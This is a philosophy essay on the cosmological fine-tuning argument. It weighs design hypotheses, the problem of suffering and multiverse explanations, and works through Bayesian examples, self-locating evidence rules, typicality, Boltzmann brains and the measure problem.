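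Roger White, in *The Argument from Cosmological Fine-Tuning*, argues that an explanation by design need not predict what it explains. If Scrabble letters on a table spell a line from *Hamlet*, we conclude that someone arranged them, though we could never have predicted that line. It is enough that writing something meaningful is "a plausible purpose" for a person to have. But here, as with the monkey that types Dante, we already know that people who quote poetry exist, whereas for a designer of universes we have only the argument from value.

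### A designer who wanted exactly this universe

Defining the designer as able and determined to produce observers does not strengthen the case for design. It makes life-permitting constants certain under the hypothesis, but a theory that "cheats", as Barnes puts it, by adding the data to its own assumptions loses as much in prior probability as it gains in likelihood.

Suppose the constants could take a trillion equally probable combinations, of which 1,000 permit observers. Suppose also that the prior probability of a designer is 1 in 100, that a designer has a 1 in 10 chance of wanting observers, and that a designer who wants them is equally likely to choose any of the 1,000 combinations. The evidence is that the constants have exactly the combination found in our universe.

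| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Probability of our constants | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | About 1 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² |
| Some designer | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| A designer who wants observers | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| A designer who wants exactly our constants | 1 in a million | 1 | 10⁻⁶ |

The last three rows describe the same possibility in more and more detail, and each beats chance by a million to one. If a designer is instead no more likely to want our combination than any other, the prior probability of a designer who wants exactly our constants falls to 10⁻¹⁴. The odds of design against chance are then 1 to 100, the same as they were at the start. The result depends on how likely designers in general are to want observers, and a more specific hypothesis only moves that probability from the likelihood to the prior.

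### Who designed the designer?

We don't generally have to explain a designer before inferring one, even if a mind capable of choosing life-permitting constants seems to need an explanation if the constants do. We can tell that somebody arranged the Scrabble letters without knowing where that person came from. White also answers the complaint that nobody understands how God could set a constant. He takes Hume's example of a voice booming from the sky and adds that it gives a cure for cancer and correctly forecasts where every raindrop will fall next week. We would be right to believe that an intelligent agent was speaking, even if we had no idea how.

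The objection has more force when it concerns prior probability. Human beings were known to exist before anyone looked at the letters, whereas the designer is an addition to the world, and a mind that can plan a universe might be at least as improbable as the constants. Swinburne argues that God is simple partly because unlimited power and knowledge need no particular numbers to specify them. Critics can answer that a mind with knowledge of every possible universe has a simple description but is not itself simple. Goff, writing in the 2025 paper by Lewis and colleagues, makes Parfit's point that theists also accept a brute fact, the existence of God, so the dispute is about which brute fact had the higher prior probability.

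### Halvorson's revolver

An all-powerful God would not need the constants to fall within a narrow range, because he could have chosen laws under which almost any values permit life. In *A Theological Critique of the Fine-Tuning Argument* (2018), Halvorson uses this point to argue that fine-tuning does not help theists. Halvorson reasons that if God made the universe, God also chose its laws, and that by choosing laws under which most universes are lifeless, God showed a preference for lifeless universes. A universe with life would then be improbable on theism too.

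Halvorson, who believes in God, illustrates this in a 2017 essay for Nautilus. Aliens capture you and make you play Russian roulette. You survive, and begin to think they wanted you to live. Then you discover that five of the six chambers held bullets. You should now conclude that your captors were hostile and you were lucky.

This is right about the revolver, but the conclusion depends on the number of chambers. Suppose hostile captors always load five of the six chambers and spin the cylinder, while friendly ones load five only one time in twenty and then secretly make sure the cylinder stops at the empty chamber. The probability that the captors load five bullets and you survive is 1/6 if they are hostile and 1/20 if they are friendly, which favours hostile captors by about 3 to 1. If the revolver instead has a billion chambers, all but one of them loaded, and the captors' habits stay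 the same, the probabilities become one in a billion and 1/20, which favours friendly captors by 50 million to 1.

Hawthorne and Isaacs (2017), in *Misapprehensions about the Fine-Tuning Argument*, state the underlying rule that laws unfriendly to life are evidence against God's existence only if they are less probable with God than without. Even then, the existence of life under those laws may be much stronger evidence for God. Halvorson's conclusion follows only if God chose the laws but left the constants to chance. A God who chose both could have chosen laws unfriendly to life, just as Dorst and Dorst's novelist need not make the hero's challenge easy. Boyce suggests that God may have done so because the most elegant laws happen to need precise constants, or because he wanted to leave a trace of his work.

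Halvorson doubts that we understand God well enough to say what kind of universe to expect, so he does not think the improbability of life disproves God. He aims his argument at theists who think they do understand God that well. He thinks fine-tuning is evidence that physicists need a new cosmological theory.

### Suffering and a God of limited power

The better we can predict what a good God would do, the harder it is to explain why the world contains so much suffering. Many theists reply that God may have reasons beyond our understanding, a position known as sceptical theism. Narveson and Goff both point out that this reply undermines the fine-tuning argument. If we cannot say that a good God would probably have prevented the Holocaust, we also cannot say that he would probably have wanted life.

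Boyce tries to rescue sceptical theists by appealing to history instead of moral insight. Many supposed revelations include the claim that God meant to create living things. Even an atheist might grant that if there is a God, one of the major religions has a fair chance of being right about this. Like Roberts and White, Boyce then treats life's existence as background and the narrowness of the life-permitting range as the evidence. But people would probably tell stories about a creator who cared for them whether or not any creator did, so the stories may be a poor guide to a creator's aims.

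Goff prefers to change the idea of God. He accepts that some goods, such as free will and serious moral choices, may be impossible without suffering, but denies that this would give a creator the right to cause that suffering. A doctor may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with that patient's organs. Goff argues that it would likewise be wrong for a creator to kill and maim people with hurricanes so that others can choose whether to help.

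Goff proposes a God of limited power, who can choose theensuing values of the constants but not the equations of physics they appear in, and who cannot interfere once the universe exists. On this view, God wanted intelligent life, so God chose constants that would eventually let it evolve, and would have taken a less painful route had there been one. The proposal also answers the objection about narrow constants, since this God had no other laws to choose from. In Goff's preferred version, God is the universe itself. Physics describes only the mathematical structure of matter, so he thinks it leaves open the possibility that God's conscious experience is what has this structure.

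Goff admits that the limits are brute facts and make the hypothesis slightly more complex, but he thinks the added complexity is acceptable. It may be greater than he suggests, because the limits must leave God with power over the constants and over nothing else. If a God with these limits is a hundred times less probable at the outset than an unlimited one, the suffering we see has to be more than a hundred times as probable given the limited God for that God to end up the more probable of the two. Goff's example of the doctor also counts against his view. The doctor has no harmless way to save the five patients, but it would still be wrong to kill the sixth. A God with no painless way to create life could likewise have refrained from creating it.

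### What fine-tuning could reveal about a designer

At most, the argument supports one or more agents able to set the constants and with an aim that observers serve. White notes that the traditional attributes of God go well beyond this. Geraint Lewis mentions the idea that our universe might be a simulation whose laws some "higher dimensional graduate student" chose for interesting results, though he says most cosmologists consider it merely quirky. If this student and a perfectly good God were equally likely to produce observers, then by Bayes's rule the existence of observers would raise the odds of each against chance by the same factor and leave the odds between them unchanged.

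The argument could favour one kind of designer over another only if they differ in how likely they are to want observers. A good designer might be more likely to want them than an indifferent one. But a cruel designer would want creatures able to suffer, so the existence of observers is little reason to believe in a kind designer rather than a cruel one. Observers may not even have been the aim, since constants that permit people also permit rocks. Hawthorne and Isaacs say that whether to believe in a God interested in life or one interested in rocks depends on how probable each was beforehand. The constants also could not show that the designer still exists, knows everything or has any interest in human affairs.

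Some believers would not want the argument to succeed on these terms. Hincks, who works at the Vatican Observatory and the University of Toronto, does not reject it outright but sees a possible conflict with the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, which holds that it is easier to say what God is not than what God is. Inferring God as the most probable cause of certain numbers risks treating God as one cause among others, which a new discovery in physics could make less probable.

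## Many universes as an explanation

Constants that permit observers would be less surprising if there were many universes with different constants. According to the multiverse hypothesis, there are many such universes, or many vast, separate regions of one universe. If there are enough of them, at least one will probably permit observers. Observers can exist only where the constants permit them, so they will find suitable constants even if nothing selected those constants for that purpose.

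Suppose that each universe permits life with a probability of 0.01, independently of the others, and that there is either 1 universe or 100. If there is one, the probability that some universe permits life is 0.01. If there are 100, it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If each universe independently has a 0.01 probability of permitting life, the probability that at least one does is 0.01 with a single universe and about 0.63 with 100. The fact that some universe permits life therefore favours 100 universes over one by about 63 to 1. This result depends on the constants varying between universes. If all 100 had the same constants, either all of them would permit life or none would, and the probability would still be 0.01.

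But we also know that *this* universe permits life. The probability of that seems to be 0.01 whether or not there are 99 others, and if so, it favours neither hypothesis. Philosophers disagree about whether our evidence is that this universe permits life or only that some universe does.

### Where physics suggests many universes

Physicists have reasons unrelated to life for considering many universes, and one comes from inflation. In many versions of the theory, inflation stops in different places at different times. Where it stops, a region like the one we observe can form, while the space around it continues to inflate. If inflating space grows eightfold in volume in the time it takes half of it to stop, four times as much space is inflating as before, and the process never ends. Physicists call this eternal inflation.

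Eternal inflation produces many regions, but they could all have the same constants. String theory could allow the constants to vary, because it has an estimated 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions and different regions could correspond to different solutions. This abundance disappointed physicists who hoped to derive the constants, but it means that even if only one in 10²⁰⁰ solutions permitted observers, 10³⁰⁰ solutions would still permit them. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, describe a universe of this kind, in which the parameters of the low-energy laws vary from one region to another.

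This gives the multiverse hypothesis a prior probability that does not rest on the existence of life, as it must to avoid the double-dipping that worries Juhl. It is hard to say how high that prior should be, because nobody has observed another region and string theory has no experimental support. As Bradley notes, in some many-universe theories every universe has the same constants, so only part of the prior goes to versions that could explain fine-tuning.

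### The inverse gambler's fallacy

Gamblers commit a fallacy when they think that a long run of losses makes a win more likely. In 1987 the philosopher Ian Hacking described the reverse mistake, in which a gambler sees a roll of double six and concludes that the dice have probably been rolled many times already that night. Earlier rolls do not make a double six on this roll any more likely. Hacking argued that people make the same mistake when they infer a long series of past universes from the fact that this one has constants suitable for life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he applied this criticism only to universes that follow one another in time.

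Roger White extended this argument to universes of every kind in 2000. In his version, known as the this-universe objection, he calls our universe α and supposes that its constants were chosen at random, independently of what other universes there are. The probability that α permits life is then the same however many others exist.

White agrees that more universes make it more probable that *some* universe permits life. But he thinks it is a mistake to reason from that weaker statement when we know the stronger one, that our universe permits life. Suppose you feel sick this morning, and someone suggests that Adam got drunk last night. Adam's drinking would make it more likely that somebody in the room feels sick, but it doesn't explain why you do.

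### Whether more universes give us more chances

In 1988 P. J. McGrath replied that Hacking's gambler could have seen any result, whereas we could not have found ourselves in a universe that rules out life. A better comparison would be someone who waits outside the casino and is called in only when a particular result comes up. If that result has a probability of 0.01 on each play, the probability of being called in is 0.01 if there is one play and 0.63 if there are 100, so being called in is good evidence of many plays.

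White answered with another story, in which you are asleep and assigned to one table, and someone will wake you only if the dice at that table come up double six. You could not have observed any other result, but waking up gives you no evidence about how many other tables there are. A selection effect therefore supports many universes only if more universes would also give you more chances to exist.

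Bradley thinks they do. We might have existed in a different universe, and even if we could not, having more universes makes it more likely that ours is among them. Suppose there are 1,000 possible universes, all equally likely to be made real. Ours then exists with a probability of 1 in 1,000 if only one is real, and 1 in 10 if 100 are. The probability that it exists and permits life is

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 with one universe, and 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 with 100.

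This favours 100 universes by 100 to 1. The philosopher Rodney Holder made a similar point in 2002.

Kai Draper, Paul Draper and Joel Pust replied on White's behalf in 2007 that White was treating the existence of our universe as background knowledge. He was asking whether fine-tuning supports many universes, but the whole factor of 100 comes from our universe's existence. Given that our universe exists, the probability that it permits life is 0.01 on either hypothesis.

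### The rule that we must use all our evidence

White's example of the sick person relies on the requirement of total evidence. Peter Epstein argued against this requirement in 2017. He claimed that when we judge the outcome of a random process, we should use only descriptions that were available before the outcome. On this view, we can use the fact that some universe permits life, but not the fact that *this* one does, because nobody could have picked out our universe in advance. In 2020 Paul Draper defended the requirement against Epstein's counterexamples, and so did Martin Barrett and Elliott Sober.

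The requirement is worth keeping because ignoring relevant facts leads to mistakes like the one about Adam. It may be compatible with the argument for many universes. Ruyant (2024), in *Indexicality, Bayesian background and self-location in fine-tuning arguments for the multiverse*, accepts the requirement but rejects White's objection because of its use of the word "this".

Ruyant imagines a researcher who tries to find out how common lung cancer is by visiting a ward where every patient has it. The researcher meets a patient called Adam and mistakenly takes this as evidence that the cancer is common, reasoning that Adam would have existed anyway and was more likely to have it if it is common. But anyone the researcher met there would have had cancer. The reasoning treats Adam as someone picked out beforehand, when the researcher could refer to him only because they met. Similarly, "this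 universe" means the one we find ourselves in, and we would not have found ourselves in any universe if none had permitted life. Ruyant concludes that this universe's existence should count as part of the evidence rather than as background knowledge.

### Rules for self-locating evidence

Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, doubt that exchanging analogies can settle the matter. They also find a gap in White's original argument. Even if every universe has a 0.01 chance of permitting life, it does not follow that we should give "α permits life" a probability of 0.01, because that probability can depend on how α got its name. Suppose there are two universes, and we use the name β for Universe One if it permits life and for Universe Two otherwise. Whichever universe β is, its chance of permitting life was 0.01. But β permits life if either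 universe does, so we should give "β permits life" a probability of 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199.

White later restated the objection without the name, in terms of what I should expect to observe. Isaacs and colleagues do the same and take the evidence to be "I am in a universe that permits life". This evidence is self-locating because it concerns one's own place in the world as well as what the world contains. There is no agreed way to reason from self-locating evidence, so they compare several rules.

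One rule, Self Indication, multiplies the prior probability of each possible world by the number of observers in it who have the same evidence as you. Another, Self Sampling, multiplies the prior probability by the share of that world's observers who have your evidence, or by zero if the world has no observers. Suppose that every life-permitting universe contains exactly one observer, and that all observers have the same evidence.

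| Rule | What it compares | With 1 universe | With 100 universes | Odds in favour of 100 | Odds if every universe permitted life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self Indication | Expected number of observers | 0.01 | 1 | 100 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| Self Sampling | Probability of at least one observer | 0.01 | 0.63 | 63 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The odds assume that the two hypotheses started out equally probable. Both rules strongly favour 100 universes, but fine-tuning matters only under Self Sampling. Under Self Indication, the odds would be the same if every universe permitted life, so the argument rests on our existence. White thought that stricter fine-tuning would weaken this argument, because extra universes would then add fewer observers. Isaacs and colleagues point out that stricter fine-tuning also reduces the expected number of observers in a single universe by the same factor.

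Both rules have unwelcome consequences elsewhere. Self Indication favours any hypothesis on which there are more people like you, whatever else you know. Self Sampling leads to the doomsday argument. Suppose a device has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity in 2200, and that otherwise people will spread through space for a billion years. People alive today would make up a far larger share of everyone who ever lives if humanity were destroyed in 2200, so Self Sampling makes doom almost certain. Its answer can also change depending on whether ants or supercomputers count as observers.

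A third rule, Compartmentalized Conditionalization, uses only the fact that *somebody* has your evidence. It favours 100 universes by a factor of between 63 and 100, depending on how detailed the evidence is. But under this rule, almost any detailed experience is evidence for many universes. Suppose you give a multiverse of 10¹⁰⁰ universes a prior probability of one in a million, and then read a 410-page book of random letters. You should become practically certain that a large multiverse exists, because somebody is far more likely to read exactly that text in one. Few philosophers or physicists accept this rule.

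### Why the theorems favour many universes

Since every known rule has problems, a better one might support White. Isaacs and colleagues prove two theorems that make this unlikely. They begin with prior probabilities for general facts, such as how many universes there are and what they contain, and consider any rule for updating these on self-locating evidence that meets certain conditions:

- However many universes there are, each has the same probability of having any given contents, independently of the others.
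- Universes that are exact duplicates give their inhabitants the same evidence.
- If two possible worlds have matching inhabited universes, with inhabitants who have the same evidence, the rule does not change the odds between those worlds.
- After updating, the probability that there are no observers is zero.

The main step of the proof is to consider only the cases in which exactly one universe is inhabited. In the example, this has a probability of 0.01 if there is one universe. If there are 100, it is

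100 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37.

An observer whose universe is surrounded by 99 empty ones has the same evidence as an observer in an identical universe that is the only one. By the third condition, the rule cannot change the odds between these two cases, so they remain 37 to 1 in favour of 100 universes. If there is only one universe, it must be inhabited, since we know there is an observer. If there are 100, two or more might be inhabited, and these extra cases can only add to the probability of 100 universes. So every rule that meets the conditions gives odds of at least 37 to 1 in favour of 100 universes.

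The first theorem applies only to multiverses with fewer than 1/*p* universes, where *p* is the probability that a universe is inhabited. The example has exactly 1/0.01 = 100 universes, so it falls just outside this limit, although the calculation still works. The second theorem applies to any finite number of universes, but it requires that if every universe were inhabited, our evidence would not favour one universe over many. Isaacs and colleagues do not claim that every reasonable rule meets this condition. Self Sampling, for example, violates it if our universe has unusually few inhabitants.

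Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the conditions. The independence of universes is an idealisation, and Isaacs and colleagues give an example in which it fails. A God who wanted at least one inhabited universe, but didn't care how many universes there were, would make a lone universe far more likely to contain life than any particular universe among many. White's supporters could also reject the third condition. Ruyant describes a view on which our origins tie us to one particular universe, so that we could not have existed in any other. If only one of 100 universes were inhabited, it might then not be ours, which would cancel the advantage of having 100. Ruyant says nobody has to accept this metaphysical view without an argument for it.

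Ruyant also questions the case for a multiverse because it usually rests on comparing a theory of how universes get their constants with a single-universe model that doesn't explain them. A fairer comparison would be with a single-universe theory that does explain them, which physicists may not have thought of yet. If such a theory gave life-permitting constants a probability of 0.63, it would account for them as well as 100 universes would.

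### Keeping "this universe exists" in the background

*Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence*, which PhilArchive lists as a manuscript by Kenneth Boyce, defends White's objection against the theorems. Boyce accepts the mathematics but returns to Draper, Draper and Pust's point that the evidence "I am in a universe that permits life" combines several facts, including that this universe exists. On this view, we have to treat that fact as background knowledge before we can find out what fine-tuning contributes.

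In Boyce's model, two coin tosses decide whether each of two rooms exists. Each room that exists has a sleeper, who wakes only if a roll of two dice comes up double six. One sleeper, Jane, wakes without knowing which room she is in. Before she takes account of her own situation, the probability that both rooms exist is 1/4. Learning "this room exists" raises it to 1/2. Under Boyce's version of Self Indication, learning that she is awake in the room leaves it at 1/2, so the double six is no further evidence that both rooms exist.

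Under Boyce's version of Self Sampling, everything Jane knows about her own position slightly lowers the probability of a second room, from 1/2 to 71/143, or about 0.497. If sleepers always woke, it would fall to 1/3. Fine-tuning can therefore matter under this rule, but only by weakening the evidence against a second room. Boyce concludes that there may be a good argument for many universes from the existence of this one, but probably not from its fine-tuning.

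Applying Boyce's method to the earlier example, with its 1,000 possible universes, shows what is in dispute.

| Rule and case | Effect of "this universe exists" | Effect of finding oneself in it | Total in favour of 100 universes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self Indication, life has probability 0.01 | × 100 | × 1 | 100 to 1 |
| Self Sampling, life has probability 0.01 | × 100 | × 0.63 | 63 to 1 |
| Self Sampling, life is certain | × 100 | × 0.01 | 1 to 1 |

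The totals match those of Isaacs and colleagues, but Boyce disagrees with them about which fact accounts for the result. Ruyant points out that how we divide our knowledge into background and evidence cannot change the final probability, if we set the priors to match. Someone who puts "this universe exists" in the background must start with odds that already include the factor of 100. White's objection leaves the two hypotheses equally probable only if they were equally probable once we took this universe's existence into account. It is hard to see why they would be if having more universes made this one more likely to exist.

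The last two rows also show why it is misleading to say that fine-tuning has no effect. Under Self Sampling, the total is 63 to 1 with fine-tuning and 1 to 1 without it. Boyce's conclusion is more convincing under Self Indication, where fine-tuning makes no difference to the total.

### Fine-tuning as evidence against an undesigned multiverse

In *The Fine-Tuning Argument Against the Multiverse*, a paper for *The Philosophical Quarterly*, Boyce and Philip Swenson argue that if White's objection succeeds, fine-tuning even counts against a multiverse that nobody designed.

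Bayes's rule shows how this can happen. Suppose the prior probabilities are 45 per cent for one undesigned universe, 45 per cent for 100 undesigned universes, and 10 per cent for a designer. If White is right, the probability that this universe permits life is 1 per cent on both undesigned hypotheses. Suppose it is 50 per cent if there is a designer. The probability of a designer then rises to about 85 per cent. The two undesigned hypotheses each fall from 45 to about 8 per cent, so the odds between them stay even.

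White's objection therefore helps people who argue for a designer, since the multiverse is the main rival explanation. *Fine-Tuning the Multiverse* (Metcalf, 2018) defends a version of the fine-tuning argument about this universe in particular and holds that the possibility of other universes does not weaken it. Both arguments depend on White's claim that other universes do not change the probability of life in this one.

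### Testing a multiverse by what a typical observer would see

We cannot see other universes, but a multiverse theory could still make predictions about ours. For example, if a theory implies that nearly all observers would measure far more dark energy than we do, our measurement counts against it. This inference assumes that we are typical observers, meaning that we can reason as if we were chosen at random from a suitable group.

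Azhar and colleagues build a general method on this assumption. A cosmological theory gives probabilities for what the whole universe contains, but not for which of its inhabitants is you. They propose that you reason as if you were a random choice from all the observers, in all the universes the theory allows, whose beliefs about themselves and their surroundings are exactly like yours at this moment. Suppose a theory allows one universe with a probability of 1/3, containing one such observer, and another with a probability of 2/3, containing two. The lone observer and one of the pair will have a heart attack within a day. Your own probability of having one is then

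(1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2) = 3/5.

Universes with more observers like you therefore count for more. If a single theory left it to a coin toss whether there would be 1 universe or 100, this method would give odds of 100 to 1 that there are 100, as Self Indication does. But Azhar and colleagues do not favour one *theory* over another because it has more observers. Otherwise, people could make any theory more probable by adding a huge population to it. The usual choice between one universe and many is a choice between theories, so the factor of 100 does not automatically apply.

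The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki reject the assumption of typicality. They call it a "selection fallacy" because no process picked us at random. They argue that our data show for certain only that at least one observer has such data. Like the first version of the argument for a multiverse, their reasoning uses only the fact that something exists somewhere. Azhar and colleagues reply that in a large enough universe, somebody will obtain almost every possible measurement, including a temperature of 5 degrees above absolute zero for the oldest light instead of the actual 2.7. If the only evidence were that somebody obtained a certain result, hardly any result could count against a theory that predicts such a universe.

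They also defend typicality with a bet that the physicist Alexander Vilenkin proposed. At a conference, 80 per cent of the guests have white hats and 20 per cent have black ones. Each guest has to bet £100 on the colour of their own hat without seeing it. If all the guests assume they are typical and bet on white, 80 per cent will win. After 20 such conferences, 99.7 per cent of them will be ahead. The example shows that assuming typicality is a good policy for a group with no further information, but not which group to use. Azhar and colleagues choose the narrowest group possible to avoid deciding whether to include Neanderthals, for instance.

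In a universe that lasts long enough, random fluctuations in almost empty space would very occasionally produce a brain with false memories of a life like yours. Physicists call this a Boltzmann brain. If the present accelerating expansion continued forever, such brains would infinitely outnumber ordinary observers. A typical observer with your memories would then be a Boltzmann brain and should expect the world to vanish almost at once. Azhar and colleagues reject theories with this implication as useless, though they don't claim to refute them. Their reason is that a Boltzmann brain could not trust the science that led to the theory.

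### The measure problem

Typicality gives clear answers only when the number of observers is finite. Eternal inflation produces infinitely many regions, so both the life-permitting and the barren ones may be infinite in number. If we list them in groups of 100, each with one life-permitting region and 99 barren ones, the share that permits life seems to be 1 per cent. But we could list the same regions by alternating between the two kinds, without leaving any out, and the share would seem to be one half. Physicists therefore need a rule for counting, called a measure. The theory does not supply one, and the problem of finding one is known as the measure problem.

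One approach is to count everything up to some cutoff and see how the proportions change as the cutoff moves later. The result depends on how one defines the cutoff. If it is a fixed time as measured by clocks, young regions vastly outnumber old ones, because inflation keeps making new regions at an ever faster rate. A typical observer would then live in a much younger universe than ours, so Azhar and colleagues consider this measure ruled out. Another measure sets the cutoff by how much space has expanded. The ratio of Boltzmann brains to ordinary observers is then finite, but it can be large or small depending on the theory's details.

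Azhar and colleagues restrict their method to universes of finite size and duration, but expect it to work for infinite ones once physicists agree on a measure. The theorems of Isaacs and colleagues are also limited to comparing one universe with a finite number of universes. Neither approach covers eternal inflation, which is one of the main physical reasons to expect many universes. Its predictions for a typical observer depend on which measure is used.
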